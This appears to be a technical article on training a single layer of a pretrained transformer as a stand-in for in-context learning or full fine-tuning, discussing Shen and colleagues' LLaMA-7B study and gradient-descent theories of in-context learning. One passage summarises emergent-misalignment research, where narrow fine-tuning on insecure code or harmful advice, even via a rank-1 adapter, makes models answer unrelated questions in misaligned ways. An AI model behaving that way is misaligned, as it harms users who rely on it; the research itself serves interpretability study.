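# Training one middle layer of a pretrained transformer as a stand-in for in-context learning or full fine-tuning

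## What a one-layer run is and what it can stand for

In a one-layer run, gradient descent updates the weights of a single layer of a pretrained language model, or of one matrix inside that layer, and all other weights stay fixed. Researchers often use such a run as a stand-in, drawing conclusions from it about how a model learns from examples in its prompt or what would have happened if they had trained the whole network.

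Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) report the best-known case in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* They took LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, and a few news headlines from the AG News dataset, each labelled with its topic. They first put the labelled headlines in the untouched model's prompt and recorded its prediction for a new, unlabelled headline. Then they trained one matrix in one middle layer on the same labelled headlines, with everything else frozen, and gave the trained model the new headline without the examples. The two sets of predictions should agree if reading examples amounts to training a small model inside the network and that small model sits in that matrix, but they did not.

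What the disagreement means depends on what the trained matrix was standing in for.

### Inside one layer

LLaMA-7B splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The vectors pass through 32 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

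Attention works through matrices of weights. For a token i whose vector (after a normalisation step) is hᵢ, the query, key and value matrices compute

qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K hᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V hᵢ

The match between token i's query and the key of token j, which is either an earlier token or i itself, sets the attention weight aᵢⱼ. Token i's weights add up to one. It receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, which a fourth matrix maps back into the residual stream. Queries and keys therefore determine where a token gets its information from, while values determine what information it gets. LLaMA does this in 32 parallel heads, each with its own slice of the matrices.

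Shen and colleagues trained only W_V, the value matrix, in one layer. For any given text, that layer receives the same input as before, because nothing below it has changed. Its queries and keys are also unchanged, so every token attends to the same places with the same weights, and only the content passed along is new. That content enters the residual stream, which all the later layers read from, so everything above the trained layer can change.

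Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, found that training one layer of a model that controls a robot arm also changed the computation in later layers, whose weights stayed fixed. After they trained one whole layer of the part that generates movements, attention in later layers shifted from the words of the instruction towards the robot's actions.

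The change is also tiny as a share of the model, which has 6.7 billion weights (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). A value matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, which is 0.25% of the total. A whole layer, with its four attention matrices and its much larger MLP, has roughly 200 million weights, or 3%. People use "training one layer" for both, although a whole layer has about twelve times as many weights as a value matrix.

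### Training on examples and reading them

Language models learn by predicting the next token. The loss for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.25 and the answer is "Sports", the loss is 1.39; at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. Gradient descent computes how the average loss L over the training examples would respond to a small change in each weight, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

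Θ₁ = Θ₀ − η ∇L(Θ₀)

Here Θ₀ stands for all the weights of the pretrained model, ∇L for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning means repeating this update on a pretrained model with new data. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. In a one-layer run the update applies only to the chosen weights W:

W₁ = W₀ − η ∇_W L(Θ₀)

The whole network still computes the loss. The list of weights that may move is just much shorter.

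In-context learning does not update the weights. The prompt contains some demonstrations, each an input with its label, followed by a new input for the model to label. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this new input the query, which is unrelated to the query matrix. M(Θ; text) denotes the output of a model with weights Θ on some text, S the demonstrations, and x the new input. The prompted model keeps its original weights Θ₀ and computes M(Θ₀; S, x), while the fine-tuned model has new weights Θ₁ and computes M(Θ₁; x) without demonstrations.

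Researchers still dispute why performance improves in the prompted case. Mao and colleagues sort the explanations into two families. In "skill recognition", the demonstrations help the model identify a task it encountered in pretraining. In "skill learning", the model learns a new input-output rule from the demonstrations, possibly by something like gradient descent. They note that most experiments in the skill-learning family used transformers with fewer than six layers, trained from scratch for the purpose, so the results may not extend to larger models. Shen and colleagues wanted to close this gap with a real pretrained model.

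### Two claims that one run can support

The first possible claim, claim A in what follows, is about in-context learning. It holds that the one-layer run imitates what the model does internally when it reads demonstrations. Some theories say that a transformer stores a small model among its own weights and performs gradient descent on it during the forward pass. If W₀ is that hidden sub-model, and W_S is what gradient descent on the demonstrations turns it into, then

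M(Θ₀; S, x) = M(Θ₀ with W_S in place of W₀; x)

Shen and colleagues define equivalence this way and require it for all demonstrations and all new inputs. They chose the value matrix because *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) had placed the hidden sub-model there. Other accounts involve different weights. For example, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that reading a context is mathematically equivalent to a small change in the weights of the MLP.

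Claim A therefore includes a guess about where in the network the hidden sub-model is. If the trained model and the prompted model disagree, in-context learning may not be gradient descent on a hidden sub-model, or the sub-model may exist but the experimenters trained the wrong weights. The disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Claim B is about fine-tuning, and prompts do not come into it. It holds that the one-layer run imitates full fine-tuning on the same data:

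M(Θ₀ with W_S in place of W₀; x) ≈ M(Θ_full; x)

where Θ_full stands for the weights after full fine-tuning. In practice most studies test something weaker, namely whether the two models reach similar scores. The usual measure is the recovered share: the gain of the one-layer run over the untrained model, divided by the gain of full fine-tuning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, call it "layer contribution". They apply it to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and find that one layer can recover most of the gain.

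A recovered share is hard to interpret without knowing which full run is in the denominator. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied forward-only fine-tuning, which changes the weights at random and measures how the loss changes instead of computing gradients. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA2-7B averaged 51.3 over nine tasks. Forward-only training of all layers raised this to 71.9, and forward-only training of a single layer near the bottom of the network raised it to 72.4, so the recovered share is about 103%. Measured against ordinary full fine-tuning with gradients, which reached 81.4, the same one-layer run recovers about 70%.

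Neither claim implies the other. Even if an update to one value matrix reproduces exactly what the prompt does (claim A), full fine-tuning on the same eight headlines could still use the other 99.75% of the weights to memorise them and produce a quite different model. If training one layer does everything that full fine-tuning does (claim B), that would show how few weights fine-tuning needs, but the prompted model might still get its answers by recognising a familiar task, without anything like a gradient.

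Shen and colleagues used the one-layer runs in their LLaMA study for claim A. They separately fine-tuned the whole model because some researchers had proposed that in-context learning resembles gradient descent on all the weights. They compared each kind of trained model with the prompted model and found a gap in both cases. They did not test whether a one-layer run predicts the outcome of a whole-model run, so the study does not justify using one-layer training as a lower-compute replacement for full fine-tuning.

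One-layer training and full fine-tuning both failed to match the prompted model, but that doesn't show that one can stand in for the other, because they could have missed in different ways. One of the study's measures counts how many of the ten most probable next tokens two models have in common. A one-layer model could share three of its ten with the prompted model, and a fully fine-tuned model could share three others, while the two trained models share none with each other. Fully fine-tuned models also differed among themselves. When Shen and colleagues compared ones from different learning rates and stopping points, most pairs had little overlap. Anyone defending claim B therefore has to say which full fine-tuning run the single layer is supposed to match.

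### Why train only one layer

The most obvious reason to train only one layer is that it takes less memory. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) puts the memory needed for fine-tuning at two to three times that needed to run the model, because the computer has to store intermediate results at every layer to compute gradients. The optimizer can push this higher. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, keeps two running averages for each weight it trains, on top of the gradient itself. That adds about 20 billion numbers when training all of LLaMA-7B, compared with 50 million for one value matrix.

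The saving in time is smaller. As Jia and colleagues explain, the layers below the trained one need no gradient computation, but the error signal still has to travel back from the output through all the layers above. By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, with half of it used to carry the error signal back and half to work out the weight updates. Training only layer 16 of 32 would then take about half the computation of a full run. The actual saving in time can be smaller than this. The method in *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation*, which does without a backward pass through the body of the model, ran 2.7 to 3.2 times as fast as full training but 2.2 times as fast as ordinary training of late layers only. This implies that training only the late layers was just 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as full training, approximately.

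Another reason applies mainly to claim A. If a hidden sub-model exists, nobody knows which weights belong to it, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. LLaMA-7B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, or 224 in total. Even if the sub-model has to consist of whole matrices, there are 2²²⁴ combinations, a number with 68 digits. Shen and colleagues call the full search "computationally infeasible", list this as a limitation of their study, and instead use the places that theory suggests. Testing the matrices one at a time is possible in principle but can still be too slow to be useful. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Adaptation Using a Single Gradient Step on 100 Samples*, make this complaint about an earlier method that pruned matrices instead of training them, and so needed no gradients.

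For claim B the search is much easier, because any layer that works will do. Jia and colleagues trained each of the 36 layers of their main robot model separately, on five tasks with three random seeds each, for a total of 540 training runs. This takes a lot of computing, but the search is finite, and each run ends with a score to compare with full fine-tuning. A sweep over single layers cannot rule out a sub-model spread over several layers.

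Finally, a small change is easier to inspect. This motive is clearest in research on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reports that training an adapter in a single layer of a 32-billion-weight model is enough to produce the effect. (An adapter is a small set of new weights added to a frozen matrix.) Turner, Soligo and colleagues went further in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* and looked for the smallest change that would do. They settled on one adapter in layer 24 of a 48-layer model, of the simplest kind there is, called rank-1. It consists of two vectors, a and b, and its effect on a matrix with input h is to add

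(a · h) b

to the output. The bracket is a single number, so the adapter always pushes in the same direction b, sometimes harder and sometimes less hard. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, call this "a valuable foothold for interpretability", and it is easy to see why. A fully fine-tuned model differs from the original in billions of numbers, and here there is one direction to study. Even a value matrix, with its 16.8 million weights, is nowhere near as readable.

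With the small adapter, up to 21.5% of the model's answers were misaligned. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also ran full fine-tunes to check that the effect did not depend on adapters, and a model of the same size reached 36%. A change small enough to read may also differ in kind from a larger one. The forum version of *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* compares the direction the rank-1 adapter learned with the main misalignment direction, which came from another fine-tune of the same base model and carried over to fine-tunes with more and larger adapters. Their cosine similarity was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

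## Why a transformer might contain a small model that it trains

Claim A requires a transformer to contain a hidden sub-model. This idea comes from experiments in which transformers read numbers instead of text; nobody found a sub-model by looking inside LLaMA. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced the design that later experiments followed. For each prompt, the experimenters drew a random weight vector w with 20 entries and some random inputs x, computed each label as y = w · x, and gave a transformer the (x, y) pairs followed by a new input. Each prompt had its own w, so the model could predict well only by working out the rule from that prompt's pairs. In late 2022, three groups tried to explain how a network with fixed weights could do this, and all three explanations involved gradient descent.

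### One attention pass as one gradient step

The simplest explanation is the one in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. The sub-model is linear: it multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W to predict a label. Its loss over N demonstrations is the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W xᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and one step of gradient descent from starting weights W₀ changes them by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

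This step changes the prediction for a new input x by

ΔW x = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · x)

Each demonstration contributes its error, multiplied by how closely its input matches the new one. Attention likewise sums values, each multiplied by how closely its key matches the query. It can do the same calculation if its matrices make the values equal to the errors and the keys and queries equal to the inputs.

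Two simplifications make the match exact. Standard attention passes the raw match scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves softmax out and uses the raw scores. The other simplification is that each token holds a whole demonstration, with input and label stacked into one vector eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ). The layer then updates every token j by

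eⱼ ← eⱼ + P Σᵢ (W_V eᵢ)(W_K eᵢ · W_Q eⱼ)

where i runs over the demonstrations and P is the matrix that maps the result back into the residual stream. Von Oswald and colleagues chose the following matrices, written in blocks with a semicolon between rows:

W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0],  W_V = [0 0; W₀ −I],  P = (η/N) I

Here I is the identity matrix. The key and query matrices keep the input and delete the label. The value matrix turns (xᵢ, yᵢ) into (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), whose second entry is the sub-model's error on that demonstration. P applies the learning rate and the averaging. Together, these matrices make the layer subtract ΔW xⱼ from the label of every token j.

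Subtracting ΔWx from a label has the same effect on the error as adding it to the prediction, because (W₀ + ΔW)x − y equals W₀x − (y − ΔWx). The layer can therefore reproduce the effect of a weight update by changing the labels and leaving W₀ fixed. The new input has no label yet, and its label slot starts at −W₀x. The layer changes this to −(W₀ + ΔW)x, and flipping the sign at the output gives the prediction after one gradient step.

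Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0, a learning rate of 0.1 and the new input 3. By ordinary gradient descent,

ΔW = −(0.1/2) [(0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2] = 0.5

so the new weight is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The attention layer gets there like this:

| Demonstration | Key | Score against the query 3 | Value (error) | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
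| (2, 4) | 2 | 6 | −4 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. P multiplies this by 0.1/2 = 0.05, which gives −1.5. The label slot of the new input goes from 0 to −1.5, and the sign flip turns this into 1.5.

The same pass lowers the labels of the demonstrations from 2 to 1.5 and from 4 to 3, leaving the part that a weight of 0.5 does not explain. A second layer with the same matrices works on these leftovers and brings the prediction to 2.625. Two steps of gradient descent give a weight of 0.875, and 0.875 × 3 is also 2.625. (The right answer is 6, so this would take quite a few more layers.)

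This proves that, with suitable weights, one head of linear attention can perform exactly one gradient step on a linear model with squared-error loss, and K layers can perform K steps. Von Oswald and colleagues extend this to sub-models that fit curves by placing an MLP before the attention layer to transform the inputs. They also handle inputs and labels that arrive as separate tokens, as they would in text, by adding an attention layer that copies each label next to its input.

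The trained weight of 0.5 appears nowhere in the layer. The starting weight W₀ sits in the lower left block of the value matrix, which is why Shen and colleagues trained W_V. But reading the demonstrations doesn't change that block, and ΔW affects only the label slots. If someone writes 0.5 into the value matrix and removes the demonstrations, the layer has nothing to attend to, so it adds nothing, and the new input's label slot keeps its earlier value. The slot would hold 1.5 only if an earlier part of the network filled it using the new weight. Taken literally, the construction does not predict that a model with a trained W_V and no demonstrations will match the prompted model, which is a reason to be careful about what the mismatch in LLaMA refutes.

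### What small trained transformers do

Training may never find the weights that work on paper. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts, each with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with their construction, whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two gave nearly identical predictions and responded to changes in the input in nearly the same way. Both got worse at the same rate on inputs larger than those in training. After a simple rescaling, averaging the trained matrices with the constructed ones did not raise the loss. This evidence is very strong, but it covers only a single layer of linear attention.

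The match between transformers and gradient descent gets weaker as the models become more realistic. Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs along the directions in which they vary most. Matching a five-layer model required tuning a separate learning rate and shrinkage factor for each layer, ten numbers in all. When softmax and normalisation were put back in, the match was worse, and achieving it required small changes to the architecture.

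Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, kept softmax and the MLPs from the start. They proved that one ordinary transformer layer can carry out any of four basic operations, such as copying numbers from one token to another or multiplying two stored matrices. Chaining these gives one gradient step on one demonstration,

w′ = w − 2α (x (w · x) − y x + λw)

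where α is the learning rate and λ penalises large weights. For inputs with d dimensions, this takes a fixed number of layers and a hidden size proportional to d. A second theorem does the same for an exact update of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), with a hidden size proportional to d². Here the small model is in the activations, the numbers that the network computes afresh for each prompt. An early layer writes w into the token vectors and later layers change it there.

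As written, the recipe chains nine operations for a single step on a single demonstration, so a 16-layer network would have room for only one step. Yet the 16-layer transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained on eight-dimensional problems agreed closely with ordinary least squares, the exact best fit to all the demonstrations, so they must have learned a more efficient method.

They also varied the depth of the models. For one-layer models, the best match was a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. For two to four layers it was ridge regression, and for eight or more it was least squares. When they added noise to the labels, the models behaved like ridge regression with the statistically optimal penalty. These results don't rule out gradient descent in the deeper models, since many gradient steps starting from zero also end at the least-squares solution. But since a two-layer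 toy model already resembles ridge regression more than a single gradient step, there is little reason to expect plain gradient descent in a 32-layer model.

The most direct evidence for a hidden small model comes from probes, small networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from the frozen model's activations. On four-dimensional problems, a probe could recover the sum of the inputs weighted by their labels from around layer 7, and the least-squares weight vector from around layer 12. Akyürek and colleagues ran the same probes on a control model for which the right weights never changed, so that it had nothing to learn from the prompt, and the probes recovered the weighted sum much less well. So something like a fitted weight vector seems to form as the network processes the prompt. But nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, whereas the constructions store these quantities in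 a form that a linear probe could read. Gradient descent and ridge regression also both produce these quantities, so finding them doesn't show which algorithm the transformer uses.

### Rewriting attention as a change of weights

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, took a route that needs no special weights. Write X′ for the token vectors of the demonstrations and X for those of the new input. If one drops softmax and a constant scaling factor, the output of an attention head for the query vector q splits in two:

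W_V X (W_K X)ᵀ q + W_V X′ (W_K X′)ᵀ q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q

The first part, W_ZSL q, is what the head would output without demonstrations. The second part acts like a change to its weights,

ΔW_ICL = Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ

Gradient descent on a linear layer changes its weights by a sum of the same form, Σᵢ δᵢ xᵢᵀ, where δᵢ is the error signal from the i-th example multiplied by the negative learning rate. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

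The equation holds for every linear attention head, trained or random, so it can't show that a head has learned to use the labels. The value vectors don't have to be errors, and in the worked example they were only because W_V was built to compute them. If W_V instead copies the input, the values become 1 and 2. The equation still holds, but ΔW = 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 whatever the labels are. Any sum Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ is a gradient step for some loss, for example −Σᵢ vᵢ · (W kᵢ) with a learning rate of 1. "Attention performs gradient descent" is therefore true by definition, but the loss may have nothing to do with the task.

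Dai and colleagues tested their account on two real language models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and reported that in-context learning and fine-tuning change attention in similar ways. However, *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) reports comparable similarity scores for untrained models.

### From "can" to "does"

Shen and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses that are easy to confuse. The weaker one is that, for a given task, there are some transformer weights with which in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent on the whole model or a sub-model. The stronger one is that this equivalence holds for any weights produced by ordinary language-model pretraining and for any well-defined task.

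The constructions by von Oswald and Akyürek prove the weaker hypothesis for linear regression. The stronger hypothesis does not follow from them. It covers every model and every task, so a single counterexample would refute it, and Shen and colleagues concede that it may be too strong. A more plausible claim, between the two, is that some pretrained models do something like gradient descent on some tasks. A failure of LLaMA on AG News would not refute that claim.

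They raise five objections to the step from the weaker hypothesis to the stronger one. I would give the most weight to the objection about training, if the section's other evidence is reliable.

The experimenters trained and tested the small transformers only on regression prompts, all in the same format of pairs followed by a new input, so the models only had to learn to fit a line to the prompt. LLaMA trained on ordinary text and learned to use demonstrations as a by-product. It may also be able to recognize a sports headline without any demonstrations, whereas the regression models could not infer w without the pairs in the prompt. These differences remove most of the support that the trained toy models seemed to give the stronger hypothesis, but they do not show that pretraining on text fails to produce such weights.

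Real attention uses softmax, which breaks the equality. In the worked example, softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into weights of 0.05 and 0.95, and the weighted sum of the values is about −3.9. Doubling the new input to 6 changes the sum only to −4.0, whereas a linear model's prediction would double. The output of softmax attention always stays within the range of the values. Work that builds on the construction often excludes this case. For example, *Rethinking Zero-Shot Time Series Classification* (2026) lists softmax, normalisation and nonlinear output heads as outside its proof.

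Later theory answers part of this. When the scores sᵢ are small, the softmax weights are close to (1/N)(1 + sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. The output is then the plain average of the values plus a term that resembles a gradient step, and a second head with the opposite sign can cancel the average. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that multi-head softmax attention trained on linear data learns a similar pattern, in which the output weights sum to zero, and approximates a "debiased" version of gradient descent. Boursier and Boyer (2025) also proved, in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, that softmax attention over independent Gaussian tokens approaches a linear operation as the prompt grows. According to *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026), the output of one softmax head on a long regression prompt ends up pointing in the direction of the first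 gradient step from zero. But a prompt of eight news headlines is short, and its words are neither independent nor Gaussian.

**The number of demonstrations.** The matrix P contains the factor η/N, but a trained network has one fixed P for prompts of every length. Shen and colleagues ask how a model would arrive at the right value, and point out that this value becomes infinite when there are no demonstrations. The point about infinity is weak, because a fixed P stays finite and has nothing to multiply when there are no demonstrations. The question about the right value has some force. If P stays at 0.05 and the two demonstrations are shown twice, so that N is 4, the layer moves the weight to 1.0 instead of 0.5. This is still a gradient step, on the summed loss instead of the average, but the step grows with the number of demonstrations. With eight, the weight reaches the correct value of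 2, and with eighteen it overshoots to 4.5, further from 2 than where it began. Softmax largely removes the problem, because its attention weights add up to one, which brings in the factor 1/N.

**Sparsity.** If the input and label each had 4,096 numbers, the constructed key and query matrices would have 8,192 rows and columns, and more than 99.99% of their entries would be zeros. The value matrix would be about 75% zeros. Shen and colleagues found a much lower share of zeros in LLaMA, counting weights below a small threshold as zeros.

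This is the weakest of their objections, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of axes. In the worked example, the key matrix is [1 0; 0 0], which is three-quarters zeros. If we rotate the token vectors and the keys by 45 degrees and adjust the other matrices to match, it becomes [½ ½; ½ ½], which has no zeros, and the layer makes the same predictions. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only the products W_KᵀW_Q and P W_V have to match their construction. A fairer test would measure something that rotation cannot change, such as how many independent directions W_KᵀW_Q preserves. That test could still count against the construction, because each of LLaMA's heads compares tokens in only 128 dimensions, so a single head could run it only for a sub-model with at most 128 inputs.

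**Weights that keep changing.** Shen and colleagues also compared versions of GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion weights, saved between steps 310,000 and 380,000 of pretraining. The key, query and value matrices changed steadily, while accuracy with eight demonstrations stayed about the same on four datasets. This suggests that in-context learning doesn't need one exact setting of the weights, which is compatible with the construction because it allows many. One can rotate the matrices as above, or double one product and halve the other, without changing any prediction, and changing P only changes the learning rate. The measured change is also an average over all the matrices, so it can't show whether the few that matter changed. The result does show that a proof for one set of weights is weak evidence about the many sets that pretraining passes through.

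### Which algorithm, and from which starting point

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, asked what the best possible weights are when a linear-attention transformer trains on random regression problems. For one layer they proved that the lowest loss belongs to a single step of preconditioned gradient descent,

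w₁ = w₀ − A ∇R(w₀),  with w₀ = 0

where R is the squared-error loss on the prompt and the matrix A gives each direction its own step size. For a direction in which the inputs have variance λ, and with n demonstrations, the step size is

1 / [ ((n + 1)/n) λ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ ]

Suppose the inputs have two dimensions, with variances 1 and 4. With very many demonstrations, the step sizes are 1 and 0.25, so the layer corrects for the uneven spread of the inputs. With two demonstrations, they fall to 0.25 and 0.12, because so little data justifies only a small step. If the variances are equal, the result is plain gradient descent, which explains why von Oswald and colleagues found their own construction in the trained layer. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that training reaches this optimum. For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues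 mostly prove a weaker result, that preconditioned gradient descent is a point where training could stop, though not necessarily the best one.

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. If a pretrained model contained a hidden sub-model and trained it with preconditioning, a one-layer run using plain gradient descent would still give different predictions, even if it trained exactly the right weights.

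The sub-model's starting weights also matter. Most of the theory assumes that they are zero and that the correct weights are zero on average across tasks. *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) drops the second assumption. If the correct weights average w⋆, it makes sense for the sub-model to start from w⋆, so its first guess for a new input x is w⋆ · x. In the construction, that guess has to be in the new input's label slot before attention begins, where the usual set-up puts a zero.

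In the worked example, one gradient step changes the weight from 1 to 1.25, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 3.75. An attention layer with the starting weight in its value matrix but a zero in the label slot computes only the change in the prediction, 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and leaves out the initial guess of 3. Xie and colleagues proved that for d-dimensional inputs, using more than d + 1 attention heads does not lower the best achievable loss. In their experiments, the gap to one gradient step remained however many heads they used. When they added a trainable vector that fills the label slot with an initial guess, a single head could match the gradient step again.

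A language model has strong priors before it reads a prompt, so its starting point is surely not zero. For the equivalence to hold, earlier layers would have to write a suitable first guess into the residual stream, and training W_V in one middle layer doesn't change those layers. Xie and colleagues looked for a sign of this in real models by adding an explicit initial guess to the prompt. This lowered the error of both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B when scoring how similar two sentences are. The models may be using the guess as a starting point for something like a gradient step, but the guess also shows them the scale and format of the answer, which would help under almost any account of in-context learning.

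## Choosing the layer, the weights and the training settings

Anyone who wants to test claim A on a real language model has to turn the theory into a list of settings, and the theory fixes only a few of them. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues points to a kind of matrix, but not to a layer of LLaMA, a learning rate or a stopping point. In outline, a one-layer run goes like this:

```
pick a layer
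W = the value matrix of that layer
freeze every other weight
repeat 200 times:
    loss = 0
    for each demonstration (x, y):
        loss = loss − log p(y | x)
    W = W − η × (gradient of loss with respect to W)
for each new input x:
    compare p(next token | x) in the trained model
    with p(next token | demonstrations, x) in the original model
```

Each demonstration is a separate training text, so the model never sees two labelled headlines together during training. If the demonstrations were also in the prompt at test time, the trained model would get the same information twice, and nobody could tell what effect the training had.

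### The LLaMA-7B protocol

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, an earlier version of the LLaMA study, give these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | W_V of one layer |
| Middle layer | one at random from layers 16 to 20, four repeats |
| Deep layer | one at random from layers 29 to 32, four repeats |
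| Demonstrations | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Loss | next-token loss on the label only, with the input as prefix |
| Learning rates | 1e-4, 5e-4, 1e-5 and 5e-5 (1e-4 means 0.0001) |
| Length | 200 epochs (passes over the demonstrations) |
| Datasets | AGNews, CB, SST-2 and RTE |
| Random seeds | three, each with its own demonstrations and order |

The task in SST-2 is to classify the sentiment of a film review, and in CB and RTE it is to decide whether one statement follows from another. Each run uses plain gradient descent on all the demonstrations at once, so each epoch is a single update and the 200 epochs make 200 updates.

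According to their description of the experiments, Shen and colleagues trained only W_V in both kinds of single-layer run. The plot captions in this version have only "one random middle layer", which could suggest that they trained the whole layer. In another set of runs, they trained all the weights of eight randomly chosen layers, with five repeats. Those runs changed about 96 times as many weights as the W_V runs. If the two sets of runs give different results, the reason could be the number of layers or the other six matrices in each layer.

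### Which layer

Shen and colleagues based the deep range on probe results from Akyürek and colleagues, which they read as a sign that the optimisation happens in the top layers. The results support that range only loosely. If relative depth is what matters, the two places where the probes began to succeed in the 16-layer toy models correspond to layers 14 and 24 of LLaMA, which are outside both ranges. A probe also shows only where a result can be read, and the weights that produced it can be in lower layers.

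The deep range has a second problem. Akyürek's construction keeps the small model in the activations, not in W_V. Training W_V in a deep layer therefore takes the choice of matrix from one theory and the choice of depth from another, and neither theory predicts that combination.

Shen and colleagues cite no theory for choosing the middle range. They include it as a comparison and describe all their choices as "intuitive subsets". Separate work on task vectors, which are middle-layer activations that carry a task from one prompt to another, gives a better reason to try the middle layers.

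The two ranges contain nine value matrices, so the runs sampled at most 4% of LLaMA-7B's 224 large matrices. Four random draws may not include every layer in a range. If the draws were independent, they would select about three different layers on average.

The plots show the mean and standard deviation over the four repeats, which could hide a success. Suppose one of the four layers held the sub-model and its trained version shared all ten of its most probable tokens with the prompted model, while the other three each shared two. The mean overlap would be 40%, which looks like failure, and the large standard deviation would be the only sign of the good layer. Plotting each layer separately would avoid this.

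A fuller search of single matrices looks feasible because each run would use at most eight short texts. Testing one matrix with four demonstration counts, four learning rates, three seeds and four datasets would take 192 runs, so testing all 32 value matrices would take 6,144.

For claim B, the experimenter wants a layer that is worth training, and several rules try to find one in advance. Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, choose layers by how much they change the model's internal representations. They run the untrained model on the task's inputs and, for models like LLaMA, record the last token's vector before and after each layer. A table K then lists how similar each pair of inputs is before the layer, and a table Q lists the same after it. The importance of the layer is

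1 − HSIC(K, Q) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(Q, Q))

where HSIC measures how strongly two such tables vary together. A layer that leaves all the similarities as they were scores zero. The rule assumes that a layer which changes the representations a lot is also a good one to train. It doesn't use the labels, so it would choose the same layers for two tasks with the same inputs and different answers.

Ogawa and colleagues used the rule to select half the layers and compared this with taking the middle half. On RoBERTa, a small language model, the rule was ahead by 0.2 points on average. On three models with about 7 billion weights, with two kinds of adapter and four tests of mathematics and coding, it did better in 13 of 24 comparisons. The middle layers did badly in one case, scoring 40.6 on a coding test where the rule's choice scored 48.2. Otherwise they look like a reasonable default for claim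 B, though a block of middle layers is much safer than any single middle layer.

Yu and colleagues use another rule for forward-only training, choosing the earliest layer whose largest activation is more than 1,000 times the mean. In LLaMA2-7B this is layer 1 (counting from 0), the second from the bottom. They found the same layer with a single calibration example as with the whole training set.

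The proposed explanation is that a random change in an early layer with very large activations affects every layer above it, which gives forward-only training a stronger signal. With ordinary gradients, most single layers gave clear gains, so there is no reason to expect the same layer to stand out.

Choosing the layer before training also avoids selection bias. If experimenters train each layer separately and report the one with the best test score, part of its lead over the other layers is due to chance.

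### Which matrix

The argument for training W_V relies on von Oswald's construction, which determines only the product of the output and value matrices. Setting W_V to the identity and moving the block that contains W₀ into the output matrix leaves the layer's predictions unchanged. The theory therefore gives an equally good reason to train the output matrix, which the single-layer runs kept frozen.

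Training W_V and training the output matrix are not interchangeable in a real model. Each of LLaMA's heads reads 128 numbers from a token and can write to the residual stream in at most 128 independent directions. Training W_V changes what a head reads but not the directions it can write in, while training the output matrix changes those directions but not what the head reads.

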